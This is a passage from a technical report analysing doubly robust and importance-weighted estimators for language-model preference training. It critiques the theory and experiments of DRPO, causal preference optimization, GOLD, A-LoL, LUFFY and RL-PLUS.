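The first requirement is that the two models' errors shrink fast enough as the number of observations, n, grows. An estimator that relies on a single flexible model inherits that model's error, which usually shrinks more slowly than the sampling error and eventually exceeds it. The bias of a doubly robust estimator depends on the product of the two models' errors. If they shrink as n^(−a) and n^(−b), their product shrinks as n^(−(a+b)) and becomes negligible next to the sampling error if a + b is greater than 1/2. Ignoring constants,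 if each model has an error of about 0.1 with 10,000 observations, the product is about as large as the sampling error, because 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 = 1/√10,000. A faster rate for one model can also offset a slower rate for the other, for example with a = 0.4 and b = 0.2.

For text, the relevant error in μ̂ is the error in the probability of the whole response. Keeping that error to 10% over 300 tokens requires an error of only about 0.03% per token if the errors all have the same sign. If both models are misspecified, neither model's error shrinks to zero, so the product of the two errors doesn't either. In the three-response example with 1,000 responses, the combined estimate has a bias of 0.12 and a standard deviation of 0.023, so a confidence interval would almost always miss the true value.

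The second requirement is cross-fitting. The analyst splits the data in two, fits both models on the first half and computes the estimate on the second, then swaps the halves and averages the two estimates. This uses all the data but never evaluates a model on observations used to fit it. Without cross-fitting, a reward model could fit the logged rewards exactly. Its prediction errors on them would then be zero, and so would the correction, however wrong the model was on other responses. With less extreme overfitting, the correction is too small.

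Chernozhukov and colleagues construct an outcome model whose error shrinks almost as fast as 1/√n, but whose prediction for each training example is shifted slightly towards that example's observed outcome. Without sample splitting, the resulting bias grows relative to the sampling error as n increases.

The simulation in *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (2025) separates the two ingredients. It uses 10,000 repetitions. Coverage is the share of 95% confidence intervals that contain the true value.

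| Estimator | Bias with cross-fitting | Coverage | Bias without | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubly robust | 47 | 94.5% | 142 | 91.1% |
| Outcome regression | 595 | 83.4% | 644 | 81.5% |
| Weighting | 756 | 85.1% | 747 | 85.3% |

Cross-fitting removed two thirds of the doubly robust estimator's bias but did little for the other two estimators, whose bias comes mainly from relying on one model. Its drawback is that μ̂ can no longer cancel sampling noise in the data it was fitted to, but the outcome model does this instead by directly subtracting the predictable part of the reward. Preference data should be split by prompt, so that both responses to a prompt fall in the same half.

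### Whether anyone can beat the product

Bonvini, Kennedy and colleagues (2024), in *Doubly-robust inference and optimality in structure-agnostic models with smoothness*, note that the standard doubly robust estimator is typically not the best possible when the analyst can make structural assumptions about the functions being estimated. Their estimator, for a setting that adds smoothness assumptions, can converge much faster under certain conditions. It can also give valid confidence intervals when one of the two models is inconsistent or converges slowly, whereas the standard estimator generally needs both models to be consistent for its intervals to be valid.

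Without such knowledge, the analyst must treat the models as black boxes and has only limits on their errors. *Causal Inference with High-Dimensional Treatments* (2026) credits Balakrishnan and co-authors with a framework for finding the smallest error that any method can guarantee from those limits alone. *Optimal use of a black-box learner in semiparametric estimation* (2026) separates approximation error, which comes from misspecification, from the stochastic error of fitting to finite data. It gives an error rate that an analyst can reach with any class of black-box models and proves that no estimator can guarantee a better one from the error limits alone. Also knowing that both true functions are close to linear, with only a few characteristics that matter, would not improve the worst case.

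*Optimally taming biases in black-box models for efficient semiparametric estimation* (2026) studies the case closest to a misspecified μ̂, where the analyst cannot estimate the treatment model consistently. The best guarantee then depends on the approximation and stochastic errors of the outcome model. A developer who cannot model the policy that generated a dataset would therefore gain more from improving the reward model on the responses that π favours than from finding a better way to combine it with μ̂. Xu and colleagues apply the doubly robust construction to preference pairs, where the outcome model predicts which response a judge would prefer.

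## Doubly robust preference optimization (DRPO)

Xu and colleagues designed doubly robust preference optimization (DRPO) for preference pairs. It combines an estimated behaviour policy μ̂ with a preference model ĝ, which predicts how likely a judge is to prefer one response to another. If either model is correct, the estimate of a policy's quality converges to the true value. The training algorithm weakens this guarantee by clipping the importance weights to a narrow range. The experiments on real data don't show how much of DRPO's success comes from the doubly robust correction.

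Xu and colleagues write π_ref for the behaviour policy μ, and π̂_ref for both its estimate μ̂ and the anchor of the KL penalty. In this report, π_ref means only the anchor.

### Total preference

DRPO tries to maximise total preference, the probability that a response from the target policy π beats one from μ:

p(π) = Σ π(y) μ(y′) P(y preferred to y′).

IPO has the same goal. A policy identical to μ scores 0.5. The definition doesn't use rewards, so it also applies when preferences are circular.

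In the three-response example, the target policy (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) has a total preference of 0.594.

### Three estimators for pairs

The direct estimator samples responses from π and averages ĝ's predictions of how often they would beat the logged responses. Because the logged responses were drawn from μ, the estimator can use them as opponents without computing μ. But any error in ĝ carries over into the estimate.

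The weighted estimator uses the recorded preferences. Let Y₁ and Y₂ be the two responses in a pair, let Z be 1 if the judge preferred Y₁ and 0 otherwise, and let w(y) = π(y)/μ̂(y). The estimate is the average over pairs of

½ [w(Y₁) Z + w(Y₂) (1 − Z)],

which is half the winner's weight. A response y wins a pair with probability 2μ(y) times its win rate. Multiplying by half of π(y)/μ(y) leaves π(y) times the win rate, as the definition requires.

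The estimator counts each pair twice, once for each response, which lowers the variance. For example, if π equals μ, every weight is 1 and the estimate is exactly 0.5. An estimator that used only Y₁ would give the share of pairs that Y₁ won, which has a standard deviation of 0.05 with 100 pairs.

Fitting μ̂ only to the preferred responses also creates a serious problem. The denominator in the weighted formula is then the distribution of preferred responses, so their weights average 1, and the estimate tends to 0.5 for every target policy, good or bad.

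The doubly robust estimator takes the direct estimate and adds the average over pairs of

½ [w(Y₁) − w(Y₂)] × [Z − ĝ(Y₁, Y₂)].

If Y₁ wins more often than ĝ predicts, and π favours Y₁ more than Y₂ relative to μ̂, the correction raises the estimate. With μ̂ and ĝ fixed in advance, and ĝ's probabilities for the two orders of a pair summing to one, the bias is

Σ π(y) × (μ(y)/μ̂(y) − 1) × (true win rate of y − win rate predicted by ĝ).

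Suppose ĝ comes from a reward model that gives A, B and C rewards of 0, 0.5 and 0.8, but C's true reward is 1. The direct estimate is then 0.572, while the true value is 0.594. The table shows the limits of the other two estimators.

| Denominator | Weighted | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|
| True μ (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) | 0.594 | 0.594 |
| μ̂ = (0.5, 0.45, 0.05) | 0.981 | 0.618 |
| Distribution of winners | 0.500 | 0.588 |

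The doubly robust estimator removes most of the error from weighting. But with μ̂ = (0.5, 0.45, 0.05) it overcorrects, as it did with rewards, and is slightly less accurate than the direct estimate.

### From the estimate to a training algorithm

DRPO chooses the policy that maximises

doubly robust estimate of p(π) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Xu and colleagues make three changes to keep training stable. At every update they sample new responses from the current model, three per prompt for summaries and two for dialogue, and score them with ĝ. The preference pairs stay fixed, but this sampling and scoring makes DRPO's compute use closer to that of online reinforcement learning than to that of DPO.

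DRPO also clips each weight to between 0.04 and 2.5, treats the clipped weight as a constant, and multiplies it by the prediction error and log π(y). This has the same gradient as the original formula when the weight is within the limits. A response whose weight is outside them still affects training, whereas in the advertising case raising a probability beyond the cap brought no further benefit.

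The last change concerns the KL penalty. For each new response, they compute

π_ref(y)/π(y) − 1 − log[π_ref(y)/π(y)].

This expression averages to KL(π ‖ π_ref), because π_ref/π averages 1 over responses from π. It is never negative, while the simpler estimate log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] can be, so it usually varies less. But the algorithm differentiates the expression with the sampled responses held fixed, which on average gives the gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π) instead. The two divergences are nearly equal while π is close to π_ref. Further away, KL(π_ref ‖ π) mainly penalises π for assigning low probability to text that π_ref produces.

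### The error theorem and three performance bounds

Let e_μ be the root mean square of μ̂(y)/μ(y) − 1 over responses from μ, and let e_g be the root mean square error of ĝ over pairs from μ. Xu and colleagues assume that neither π/μ nor π/μ̂ ever exceeds some limit 1/ε. For n pairs, the mean squared error of the doubly robust estimate is then the semiparametric efficiency bound plus terms of order

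e_g/n + e_μ/n + e_μ² × e_g².

The first two terms are extra variance, which shrinks with more data. The last term is the squared bias. If both errors shrink, and their product shrinks fast enough, the estimate reaches the efficiency bound in large samples.

The last term also has a hidden factor of 1/ε², so the bias can be as large as e_μ × e_g / ε. In the example with μ̂ = (0.5, 0.45, 0.05), e_μ is 0.18 and e_g is 0.019. Their product is 0.003, but the largest weight is 12, which raises the upper limit on the bias to 0.040. The actual bias is 0.024.

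Xu and colleagues then bound how far each trained policy's average reward falls below the best possible, assuming Bradley-Terry preferences. They compare DRPO and DPO with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method that samples responses from the current model and scores them with a reward model. In the table, e_r is the reward model's error, v measures the complexity of the policy class, and c is a positive constant. The table omits smaller terms.

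| Method | Effect of the KL penalty | Effect of limited data | Effect of model errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRPO | β | √(v/n) | e_μ × e_r |
| PPO | β | √(v/n) | e_r |
| DPO | exp(−c/β) | √(v/n)/β | e_μ |

For DPO, e_μ measures the reference model's error as an estimate of μ, using a stricter measure that penalises both overestimates and underestimates. Without the Bradley-Terry assumption, a similar bound holds for DRPO's shortfall in total preference, with e_g in place of e_r.

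### What the bounds prove

These are upper bounds, so a smaller one gives a better guarantee but doesn't prove that the policy is better. Suppose that μ̂ is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and the reward model gives A, B and C rewards of 0, 0 and 1. Then e_μ is 0.64, so the product e_μ × e_r is smaller than e_r alone. The reward model still correctly ranks C first. But the doubly robust correction multiplies the reward model's error on B by four and gives B a win rate of 0.77, above C's 0.66. With a negligible KL penalty, PPO would choose C and get a reward of 1, while DRPO would choose B and get 0.5.

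The hidden constants also affect which error term is smaller. In the proofs, PPO's term has a factor of 1/√ε and DRPO's has a factor of 1/ε. Ignoring other constants, DRPO's term is smaller only if e_μ, the relative error in μ̂, is below √ε. For example, if the largest importance weight is 100, this error must be under 10%.

The reference error in DPO's bound depends on a restricted policy class. Xu and colleagues assume that the class contains DPO's optimum anchored on the true μ. If it also contains the optimum for the wrong anchor, DPO learns the correct reward differences with either anchor, and the anchor matters little when β is small. In the three-response example with β = 0.05, DPO's average reward exceeds 0.999 whether the anchor is μ or μ̂. The proof also requires μ to give every possible response a fixed minimum probability, which is unrealistic for long text.

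Xu and colleagues argue that the bounds for PPO and DPO are tight. In certain settings, for example with a linear reward, PPO's loss grows in proportion to the reward error, and DPO with a wrong reference model can keep a gap that more data never closes. These examples show that the worst cases can occur, but a developer can't tell from them whether a particular dataset resembles those cases.

None of the three bounds gives a useful number for a language model. If v is comparable to the number of parameters, a model with a billion parameters trained on 100,000 pairs has √(v/n) = 100, but a shortfall in total preference can never exceed 1.

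### A test with known answers

Xu and colleagues tested the estimator in a setting where they knew both μ and the true preferences. They fine-tuned GPT-Neo-125M, a small open model, on IMDb film reviews and had it complete reviews from their first five words. They used a sentiment classifier to determine preferences between completions, with a Bradley-Terry model favouring more positive reviews. They trained a policy by DPO on these pairs and estimated its total preference. Sampling fresh responses from both policies for 25,000 test prompts gave a true value of 0.681.

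The correct μ̂ was the fine-tuned model that generated the responses, and the wrong one was the same model before fine-tuning. The correct ĝ was the classifier itself, and the wrong one returned a random number between 0 and 1. Over 500 simulations, the estimator with both models wrong had by far the largest error and barely improved beyond 800 pairs. Correcting either model reduced the error substantially.

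They repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B, a model more than 50 times larger. The table shows the mean squared errors.

| Pairs | Both correct | Wrong ĝ | Wrong μ̂ | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.0022 | 0.0249 | 0.0669 | 0.2652 |
| 1,000 | 0.0012 | 0.0188 | 0.0214 | 0.0693 |
| 2,000 | 0.0007 | 0.0168 | 0.0134 | 0.0433 |
| 3,000 | 0.0004 | 0.0166 | 0.0084 | 0.0460 |

With a correct ĝ and a wrong μ̂, the error keeps falling as the theory predicts, although with 3,000 pairs it is still about 20 times as large as with both correct. With a correct μ̂ and a wrong ĝ, it levels off at around 0.016, which corresponds to a lasting error of about 0.13. This is probably because Xu and colleagues capped the weights, at 100 when μ̂ was correct and at 40 when it was wrong, so even the correct μ̂ didn't give correct weights.

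A random ĝ averages 0.5, so using it alone would give every policy a total preference of about 0.5. If the true value for the larger model is also near 0.68, the correction moved the estimate only about a third of the way from 0.5 to the true value. With both models wrong, the estimate was less accurate than guessing 0.5, which would have had a mean squared error of 0.033.

The test confirms double robustness for models that are either exactly right or very wrong. It doesn't cover the case that caused problems in Kang and Schafer's simulation, where both models were slightly wrong. The test also didn't require estimating the correct μ̂ from data.

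### Summaries, dialogue and AlpacaEval

In their experiments with real preferences, Xu and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on the TL;DR summaries and Qwen2.5-1.5B on Anthropic's dialogue dataset. One version of DRPO takes ĝ from a Bradley-Terry reward model, the one PPO also uses. The other uses a general preference model, which can represent circular preferences. GPT-4o-mini compared the responses in shuffled order.

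On TL;DR, both versions clearly beat DPO and PPO at all three sampling temperatures tested. On dialogue, the general version did best. The Bradley-Terry version won 57% of comparisons with PPO but matched DPO.

Xu, Ye and colleagues compare DRPO with more methods in their conference slides for *Doubly robust alignment for LLMs*. For AlpacaEval 2, they used the policies trained on dialogue and replaced GPT-4 Turbo's reference answers with the SFT model's, because every method had lost heavily to GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo remained the judge, and the AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled.

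| Method | DRPO's win rate against it on TL;DR (%) | Its win rate against the SFT model on AlpacaEval 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Not listed | 83.9 |
| Dr. DPO | 72.5 | 92.2 |
| rDPO | 65.0 | 86.9 |
| cDPO | 63.5 | 85.1 |
| Contrastive preference optimization | 90.0 | 73.6 |
| ORPO | 57.5 | 75.9 |
| IPO | 98.5 | 78.3 |
| RSO | 69.5 | 80.6 |
| DRPO | – | 86.4 |

DRPO won every comparison on TL;DR but came third on AlpacaEval 2, behind two versions of DPO designed for noisy labels. Each AlpacaEval score has a standard error of roughly 1 point, so Dr. DPO's 5.8-point lead is unlikely to be chance, but DRPO's 2.5-point lead over DPO could be. The TL;DR win rates are all multiples of 0.5%, as they would be with 200 prompts. In that case, the 57.5% win rate against ORPO has a standard error of 3.5 points.

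Poor tuning is a more likely explanation than a wrong μ̂ for DRPO's 98.5% win rate against IPO. IPO has the same goal as DRPO and never divides by μ̂, and Xu and colleagues ran DPO and its variants with default settings in most cases. They did tune PPO, but report that they tuned DRPO very little.

### Whether the win rates isolate a wrong reference model

Xu and colleagues suggest that a wrong reference model probably contributed to DPO's poor results on TL;DR, and that DRPO's success with the same model shows its robustness. Their SFT model was trained on human-written summaries, while the responses in the preference data came from several policies, so the model was almost certainly a poor estimate of μ. But DPO doesn't need an estimate of μ if its three ideal conditions hold. Unlike DPO, DRPO also uses a separate preference model and samples new responses during training, and either difference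 could explain the gain.

The comparison between PPO and the Bradley-Terry version of DRPO is closer, because both use the same reward model and sample new responses. But they differ in their objectives as well as in the correction. PPO maximises the predicted reward, which a policy can drive up by exploiting the reward model's mistakes, while DRPO maximises a win probability, which cannot exceed 1 however large the predicted reward. On dialogue, PPO tended to collapse into repeating high-reward tokens when the reward model was overconfident.

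The results on the two datasets weakly suggest that DRPO's advantage over DPO comes from robustness to a wrong μ̂. The advantage was smaller on dialogue, where Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the SFT model on both the preferred and rejected responses, which should make it a better estimate of μ than the TL;DR model. However, the task, the base model and the reward model also differed between the datasets.

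A clean test would keep ĝ and the anchor fixed and change only the denominator, using the true sampler in one run and a wrong model in another. A third run with every weight set to zero would show whether the correction helps at all. The IMDb setup would allow this test, because the researchers know its sampler.

### The assumptions on long responses

For a whole response, e_μ depends on how the errors in the token probabilities multiply. Suppose that, on text from μ, the ratio of μ̂'s token probability to the true one has a root mean square distance of δ from 1 at every position. For a response of H tokens,

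e_μ = √((1 + δ²)^H − 1).

| Error per token (δ) | e_μ for 128 tokens | e_μ for 300 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| 5% | 0.61 | 1.06 |
| 10% | 1.60 | 4.33 |

When e_μ exceeds 1, the product e_μ × e_r is larger than e_r, so DRPO's bound is no better than PPO's, even before including the factor of 1/ε. An error of 5% per token over 300 tokens is enough to raise e_μ above 1.

The assumption of bounded ratios becomes less realistic as training moves π away from μ. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the weights can then have high variance, and they limit it by clipping the weights to between 0.04 and 2.5. For a 128-token summary, the unclipped weight exceeds the cap if π gives each token a probability 0.8% higher than μ̂ does, and falls below the floor if each probability is 3% lower. A policy that has moved far from the data gives most logged responses almost no probability, but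 the algorithm still gives each of them a weight of 0.04.

Clipping protects the estimate from a very wrong μ̂ but also removes most of the benefit of a correct one, so the policy depends mainly on ĝ, as in PPO. In the three-response example with the same ĝ as before, these limits give an estimate of 0.580 whether the denominator is the true μ or μ̂ = (0.5, 0.45, 0.05). Without clipping, the true μ would give 0.594, and the direct estimate is 0.572.

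The KL penalty has no doubly robust correction. In their theorem, Xu and colleagues deal with this by letting β shrink to zero as the data grow, but they trained with β = 0.04. Even with a perfect estimate of total preference, the optimal policy would still depend on the anchor, as in IPO. In the example, anchoring on μ̂ instead of μ would lower C's probability from 0.81 to 0.65. If π_ref makes a long response 20 times too unlikely, this has the same effect as lowering its win rate by 12 percentage points.

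The estimator does not require the anchor and the denominator to be the same model, so a developer could use separate models here too. Xu and colleagues write in their slides that they usually use a pre-trained or SFT model as the reference policy.

### Fitting both models on separate data

Xu and colleagues assume that μ̂ and ĝ are fitted on data separate from the pairs used in the estimate. As with cross-fitting, this loses the cancellation of sampling noise that plain weighting gets when μ̂ is fitted on the same pairs, but subtracting ĝ's predictions makes up for much of the loss. When ĝ is correct, its prediction errors average zero, so multiplying them by an error in a separately fitted μ̂ adds no bias.

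The dialogue experiment doesn't appear to use separate data. The SFT model and the preference models were all trained on the preference data. The SFT model made three passes over it, so it probably overestimates the probability of the logged responses and makes their weights too small. Xu and colleagues used the reward model from its first pass, which was 72.1% accurate, because later versions overfitted. An overfitted ĝ would also make the correction too small.

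### Texts with numerical outcomes

A year before DRPO, *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency, 2024) applied doubly robust estimation to texts that each have one numerical outcome, such as a rating. Its causal preference optimization weights each outcome by the target model's probability for the text, divided by the probability that the experiment showed that text to a reader. The doubly robust version adds an outcome model, which scores texts sampled from a fixed model rather than from the current one. These scores are also reweighted, with the fixed model's probability for the text as the denominator, which can be computed directly.

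Lin and colleagues argue that when researchers assign texts to readers at random, the weights are known exactly. If a corpus has n texts and each reader sees one at random, every text has probability 1/n. The estimate would then be unbiased even if the outcome model were wrong. But a language model can also write texts outside the corpus, which have probability zero in the experiment, so overlap fails. With 1/n as the denominator, the weighted term sums outcomes only over texts in the corpus, as it does when μ̂ has memorised its data.

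In their experiments, they replaced 1/n with probabilities from Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on the corpus. These probabilities estimate how likely the original writers were to produce a text, which makes more sense as a denominator for newly generated text. However, the guarantee no longer holds, because it relied on knowing the assignment probabilities. They also fine-tuned the model on the same texts they weighted, although their theorem calls for a separate sample.

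The experiments tested the methods on online comments, where the goal was less hateful text, and on short passages arguing for US support of protesters in Hong Kong. GPT-4 compared completions for 2,000 prompts per dataset. Using the outcome model alone is equivalent to a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback.

| Comparison | Hate speech (%) | Hong Kong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting against fine-tuning only | 51.7 | 52.8 |
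| Weighting against outcome model alone | 53.8 | 54.2 |
| Doubly robust against fine-tuning only | 52.4 | 47.7 |
| Doubly robust against outcome model alone | 56.0 | 48.2 |
| Doubly robust against weighting | 51.8 | 44.1 |

The margins of error are about 2.2 points. Adding the outcome model may have helped slightly on hate speech, but it clearly hurt on the Hong Kong texts, where Lin and colleagues found outcomes hard to predict. The verdicts of the judge, GPT-4, are also noisy. Its agreement with human annotators was 0.22, and the annotators' agreement with each other was 0.17, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

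Lin and colleagues then trained the outcome model on Hong Kong data with the sign of every outcome reversed. For each method, they compared the policy trained with the original outcome model against the one trained with the reversed model. A perfectly robust method would give each policy a 50% win rate. When training used the outcome model alone, the policy trained with the original model won 54.6% of comparisons, so the reversal did harm. With the doubly robust method, it won 45.6%, which means the reversed model produced the better policy.

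The zero point of the outcomes may explain this. Subtracting a constant from every prediction changes nothing if both sets of weights average 1, but with long texts they rarely do. A reversed model predicts about −60 for a passage with an outcome of 60, so the weighted term raises the probability of that passage twice as strongly as it would without an outcome model. The other term lowers the probability of generic text from the fixed model. Together, the two terms could have kept the policy closer to persuasive writing about Hong Kong, even though the outcome model was wrong.

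### Follow-up work in 2026

*DeDPO* (2026) uses a similar correction to train image generators. Its outcome model is a cheap artificial judge, and a set of human labels corrects errors in the judge's labels. The trained models matched or exceeded those trained entirely on human labels. Because the correction addresses errors in the labels, this result provides little evidence about the effect of a wrong μ̂.

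*Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) lists DRPO among the methods for estimating win rates and mentions an extension that also uses annotators' response times. The paper recommends sensitivity analysis for preference data that violate the standard assumptions. A developer using DRPO could, for example, multiply the probabilities that μ̂ assigns to long responses by a range of plausible factors and check whether the ranking of candidate policies changes.

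## Responses from another model whose probabilities are unknown

Many developers train on stored answers from a stronger model or from people, without knowing the answers' probabilities. Importance weighting needs those probabilities as its denominator, so developers substitute a constant, a smaller model fitted to the answers, or a mixture of stand-ins. Some of these methods outperform training without the stored answers, although none of their denominators is likely to be close to the behaviour policy μ. The weights seem to help by changing how strongly each token affects training.

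### A constant denominator

A denominator that is the same for every response does not affect which policy scores highest, so training maximises Σ π(y)μ(y)r(y) instead of Σ π(y)r(y). In the three-response example, this favours B (0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20) over the best response, C (0.1 × 1 = 0.10), as a memorised μ̂ does. The table compares several objectives for a model that can represent any policy, with unlimited data and no KL penalty.

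| Objective | Optimal policy (A, B, C) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct weights: Σ π r | (0, 0, 1) | 1.00 |
| Constant denominator: Σ π μ r | (0, 1, 0) | 0.50 |
| Constant denominator, every reward set to 1: Σ π μ | (1, 0, 0) | 0.00 |
| Supervised fine-tuning: Σ μ log π | (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) | 0.30 |
| Reward-weighted fine-tuning: Σ μ r log π | (0, 0.67, 0.33) | 0.67 |

An early example for text is GOLD (generation by off-policy learning from demonstrations). Pang and He (2020), in *Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations*, wanted to learn from human-written summaries, questions and translations. They considered estimating μ from the data but chose a simpler approach, giving each of the N demonstrations a probability of 1/N and all other text a probability of zero. This is the same denominator that a μ̂ would reach by memorising the data. They also replaced the product of ratios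 over a response with a separate weight for each token, so the gradient for a token is

π(token) × return × gradient of log π(token),

where the return is the sum of the rewards that follow. Ordinary supervised training has the same gradient without the first two factors. Because of the factor π(token), GOLD learns most from tokens that the model already finds likely. With equal returns, its optimum puts all the probability on the most common next token at each position.

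A constant denominator suits GOLD's purpose better than the example suggests. Pang and He wanted text that a person would be likely to write, so their ideal reward was a measure of μ. If r(y) = μ(y), the correct objective for a single decision is Σ π(y)μ(y), and a constant denominator gives this same objective when every demonstration has a reward of 1. Their best versions use a fitted estimate of μ as the reward, so they favour common text twice. A constant denominator does more harm when the reward measures something unrelated to how common a response is.

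On question generation, GOLD raised BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a human reference, from 14.2 to 16.1. Human judges preferred GOLD's questions in 38% of comparisons and the ordinarily trained model's in 28.5%, with the rest tied. Perplexity on held-out human text, which rises as a model gives that text less probability, rose from 29 to 158. Sampling randomly from the 20 most likely tokens lowered BLEU from 14.1 to 10.1 for the ordinary model but only from 16.1 to 15.4 for GOLD. The higher perplexity and the smaller drop in BLEU are what one would expect if GOLD had moved probability to the most common continuations.

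Pang and He argue that one good output is enough for most of these tasks. *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance* (2023) reports that GOLD had the highest repetition rate and the lowest diversity of the methods it compared.

### A fine-tuned model as the denominator

Baheti, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Leftover Lunch*, use a reference model fine-tuned on the data as μ̂. Their method, Advantage-Leftover Lunch (A-LoL), treats the whole response as one decision and multiplies the gradient of log π(y) by

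[r(y) − V̂(x)] × clip(π(y)/π_ref(y), 1 − ε, 1 + ε),

where V̂(x) predicts the average reward of the reference model's own responses to the prompt. The bracket is called the advantage. The method discards responses with a negative advantage and samples the rest in proportion to it. Because the advantage also multiplies the gradient, a response's total influence grows with the square of its advantage.

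The main A-LoL experiment used Anthropic's dialogue dataset. The reference model had 7 billion parameters, far fewer than the models that wrote most of the responses, so μ̂ was almost certainly misspecified. But A-LoL learns only from the preferred response in each pair, so the correct μ here is the distribution of preferred responses. Fitting the reference model to those responses would therefore be right for this method, although it biases the estimate for pairs.

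Baheti and colleagues compared several weights, both with the raw reward and with the advantage. The dialogue scores come from a separate reward model and are averages over three training runs. The Reddit scores are for models trained on popular replies, and each is the sum of five automatic measures.

| Weight | Dialogue, raw reward | Dialogue, advantage | Reddit, raw reward | Reddit, advantage |
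|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8 | 56.4 | 2.97 | 3.15 |
| π/π_ref, clipped | 55.1 | 57.3 | 2.95 | 3.15 |
| π/π_ref for each token, clipped | – | 57.6 | – | 3.28 |
| Constant denominator | 54.5 | – | 3.03 | – |

With the raw reward, the three dialogue scores differed by at most 0.6 points, which is close to the 0.3 to 0.6 points by which scores varied between runs. Switching from the raw reward to the advantage made a larger difference than changing the weight. The constant denominator did best of the raw-reward methods on Reddit, but its replies were repetitive, with only 41% of three-word sequences distinct, compared with 65% when every weight was 1.

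The clipping partly explains why the denominator had so little effect. Training starts with π equal to π_ref, so every weight starts at 1, and clipping keeps the weights near 1 if ε is small, so even a much better or worse μ̂ could not have changed the results very much.

### Setting the teacher's probability to one

More recent methods add a teacher's solutions to online reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. They build on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several solutions to a problem, gives each correct one a reward of 1, and computes each solution's advantage as its reward minus the group's average. If the model never solves a problem, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced LUFFY, which replaces one of eight solutions with a correct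 one from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model.

The weight for a teacher's token should be π(token)/μ(token). Yan and colleagues set μ to 1 for every token, which saves computation, lets them use existing datasets, and avoids having to reconcile the two models' different tokenizers. This value is nearly correct where the teacher was almost certain of its next token, as it may often be in the middle of a calculation. Elsewhere the weight is too small, by a factor of 10 if the teacher gave the token a probability of 0.1. The weight is never too large, which avoids the extreme weights that an underestimated μ can produce.

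With these weights, the model quickly stopped exploring alternatives. Tokens that it found unlikely had almost no influence, and those were the ones from which it had most to learn. Yan and colleagues therefore replace the weight π with π/(π + 0.1). The gradient of log π is then multiplied by

0.1π/(π + 0.1)²,

which is largest at π = 0.1. LUFFY's average score on six mathematics benchmarks, with Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the model, was 50.1, compared with 45.5 for reinforcement learning without the teacher. Supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's solutions followed by reinforcement learning scored 48.2.

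Yan and colleagues prove that training with bounded weights converges at a standard rate, and say this holds for any well-defined μ. But in the proof they move each weight outside the average, as though it were unrelated to the gradient it multiplies. When weights and gradients are related, as they are here, the average update can move the model towards a different goal. In the three-response example, a constant denominator leads training steadily to B. Setting every token's probability to 1 also doesn't give a well-defined distribution unless the teacher has only one possible continuation.

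The wrong denominator probably does less damage here than it would with preference data. All the stored solutions are correct, so training cannot favour a common mediocre answer over a rare good one. The model also generates seven of the eight solutions itself, and their probabilities are known.

### RL-PLUS and its claim of optimality

RL-PLUS, from Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *RL-PLUS*, uses the same kind of data with a more elaborate denominator. Let π_old be the model's policy before the current update. The estimate of the teacher is the average of π_old and a uniform distribution U:

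μ̂ = ½π_old + ½U.

The weight is then 2π/(μ̂ + π_old). A further factor, (1 − π)^0.5, gives more emphasis to correct tokens that the model finds unlikely.

Dong and colleagues prove that μ̂, the average of π_old and U, is "Bayes-optimal". They assume that the teacher is either π_old or U, with a probability of one half each, and show that μ̂ then minimises the expected squared error. The algebra is correct, but the teacher was DeepSeek-R1, which has zero probability under this assumption. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that μ̂ is close to R1.

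The theorem also does not take the data into account. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, U gives each token a probability of 0.00001, while π_old gives most tokens of a sensible solution a much higher probability. After seeing one long solution, a Bayesian with these two candidates would be almost certain that the teacher was π_old. The weight would then be about π/π_old, and π_old did worst of the three simpler denominators that Dong and colleagues tested.

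They also assume that the space of possible solutions has a volume of 1, which makes U equal to 1 everywhere. For single tokens, this is the same constant that LUFFY uses, so μ̂ is halfway between π_old and 1. If U were 0.00001 instead, π/μ̂ would be close to 2 for nearly every token, and training would resemble ordinary imitation.

The table shows the resulting factor on the gradient of log π for a teacher's token when π equals π_old, leaving out the advantage.

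| Token's probability under the current model | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Teacher's probability set to 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| LUFFY, with the reshaped weight | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| RL-PLUS, with U = 1 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.31 |

Both methods reduce the influence of tokens to which the model already assigns a probability near 1, and give very unlikely tokens more influence than a constant denominator would.

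The second π_old in the denominator comes from multiple importance sampling, which corrects data pooled from several policies. In the three-response example, suppose π_old equals π = (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), and the analyst knows μ exactly and uses the weight 2π/(μ + π_old). Responses from μ then give an average of 0.30, and responses from π_old give 1.10. If half the data come from each, the combined average is 0.70, which is correct. RL-PLUS applies this weight only to the teacher's solutions, whose average alone would be far too low. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces bias and accept it to reduce variance, but their bound on the bias requires the teacher's true probability in the denominator.

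Yan et al. and Dong et al. trained the same model on the same type of data, so their ablations can be compared. The scores are averages over the same six benchmarks.

| Treatment of the teacher's solutions | Score |
|---|---|
| None used | 45.5 |
| Added imitation loss | 40.1 |
| π/π_old | 41.7 |
| π/1 | 44.4 (Yan and colleagues), 44.6 (Dong and colleagues) |
| π/μ̂, with RL-PLUS's μ̂ | 47.5 |
| π/1, reshaped | 47.8 |
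| LUFFY: reshaped, no clipping | 50.1 |
| RL-PLUS without the factor (1 − π)^0.5 | 50.9 |
| RL-PLUS | 53.4 |

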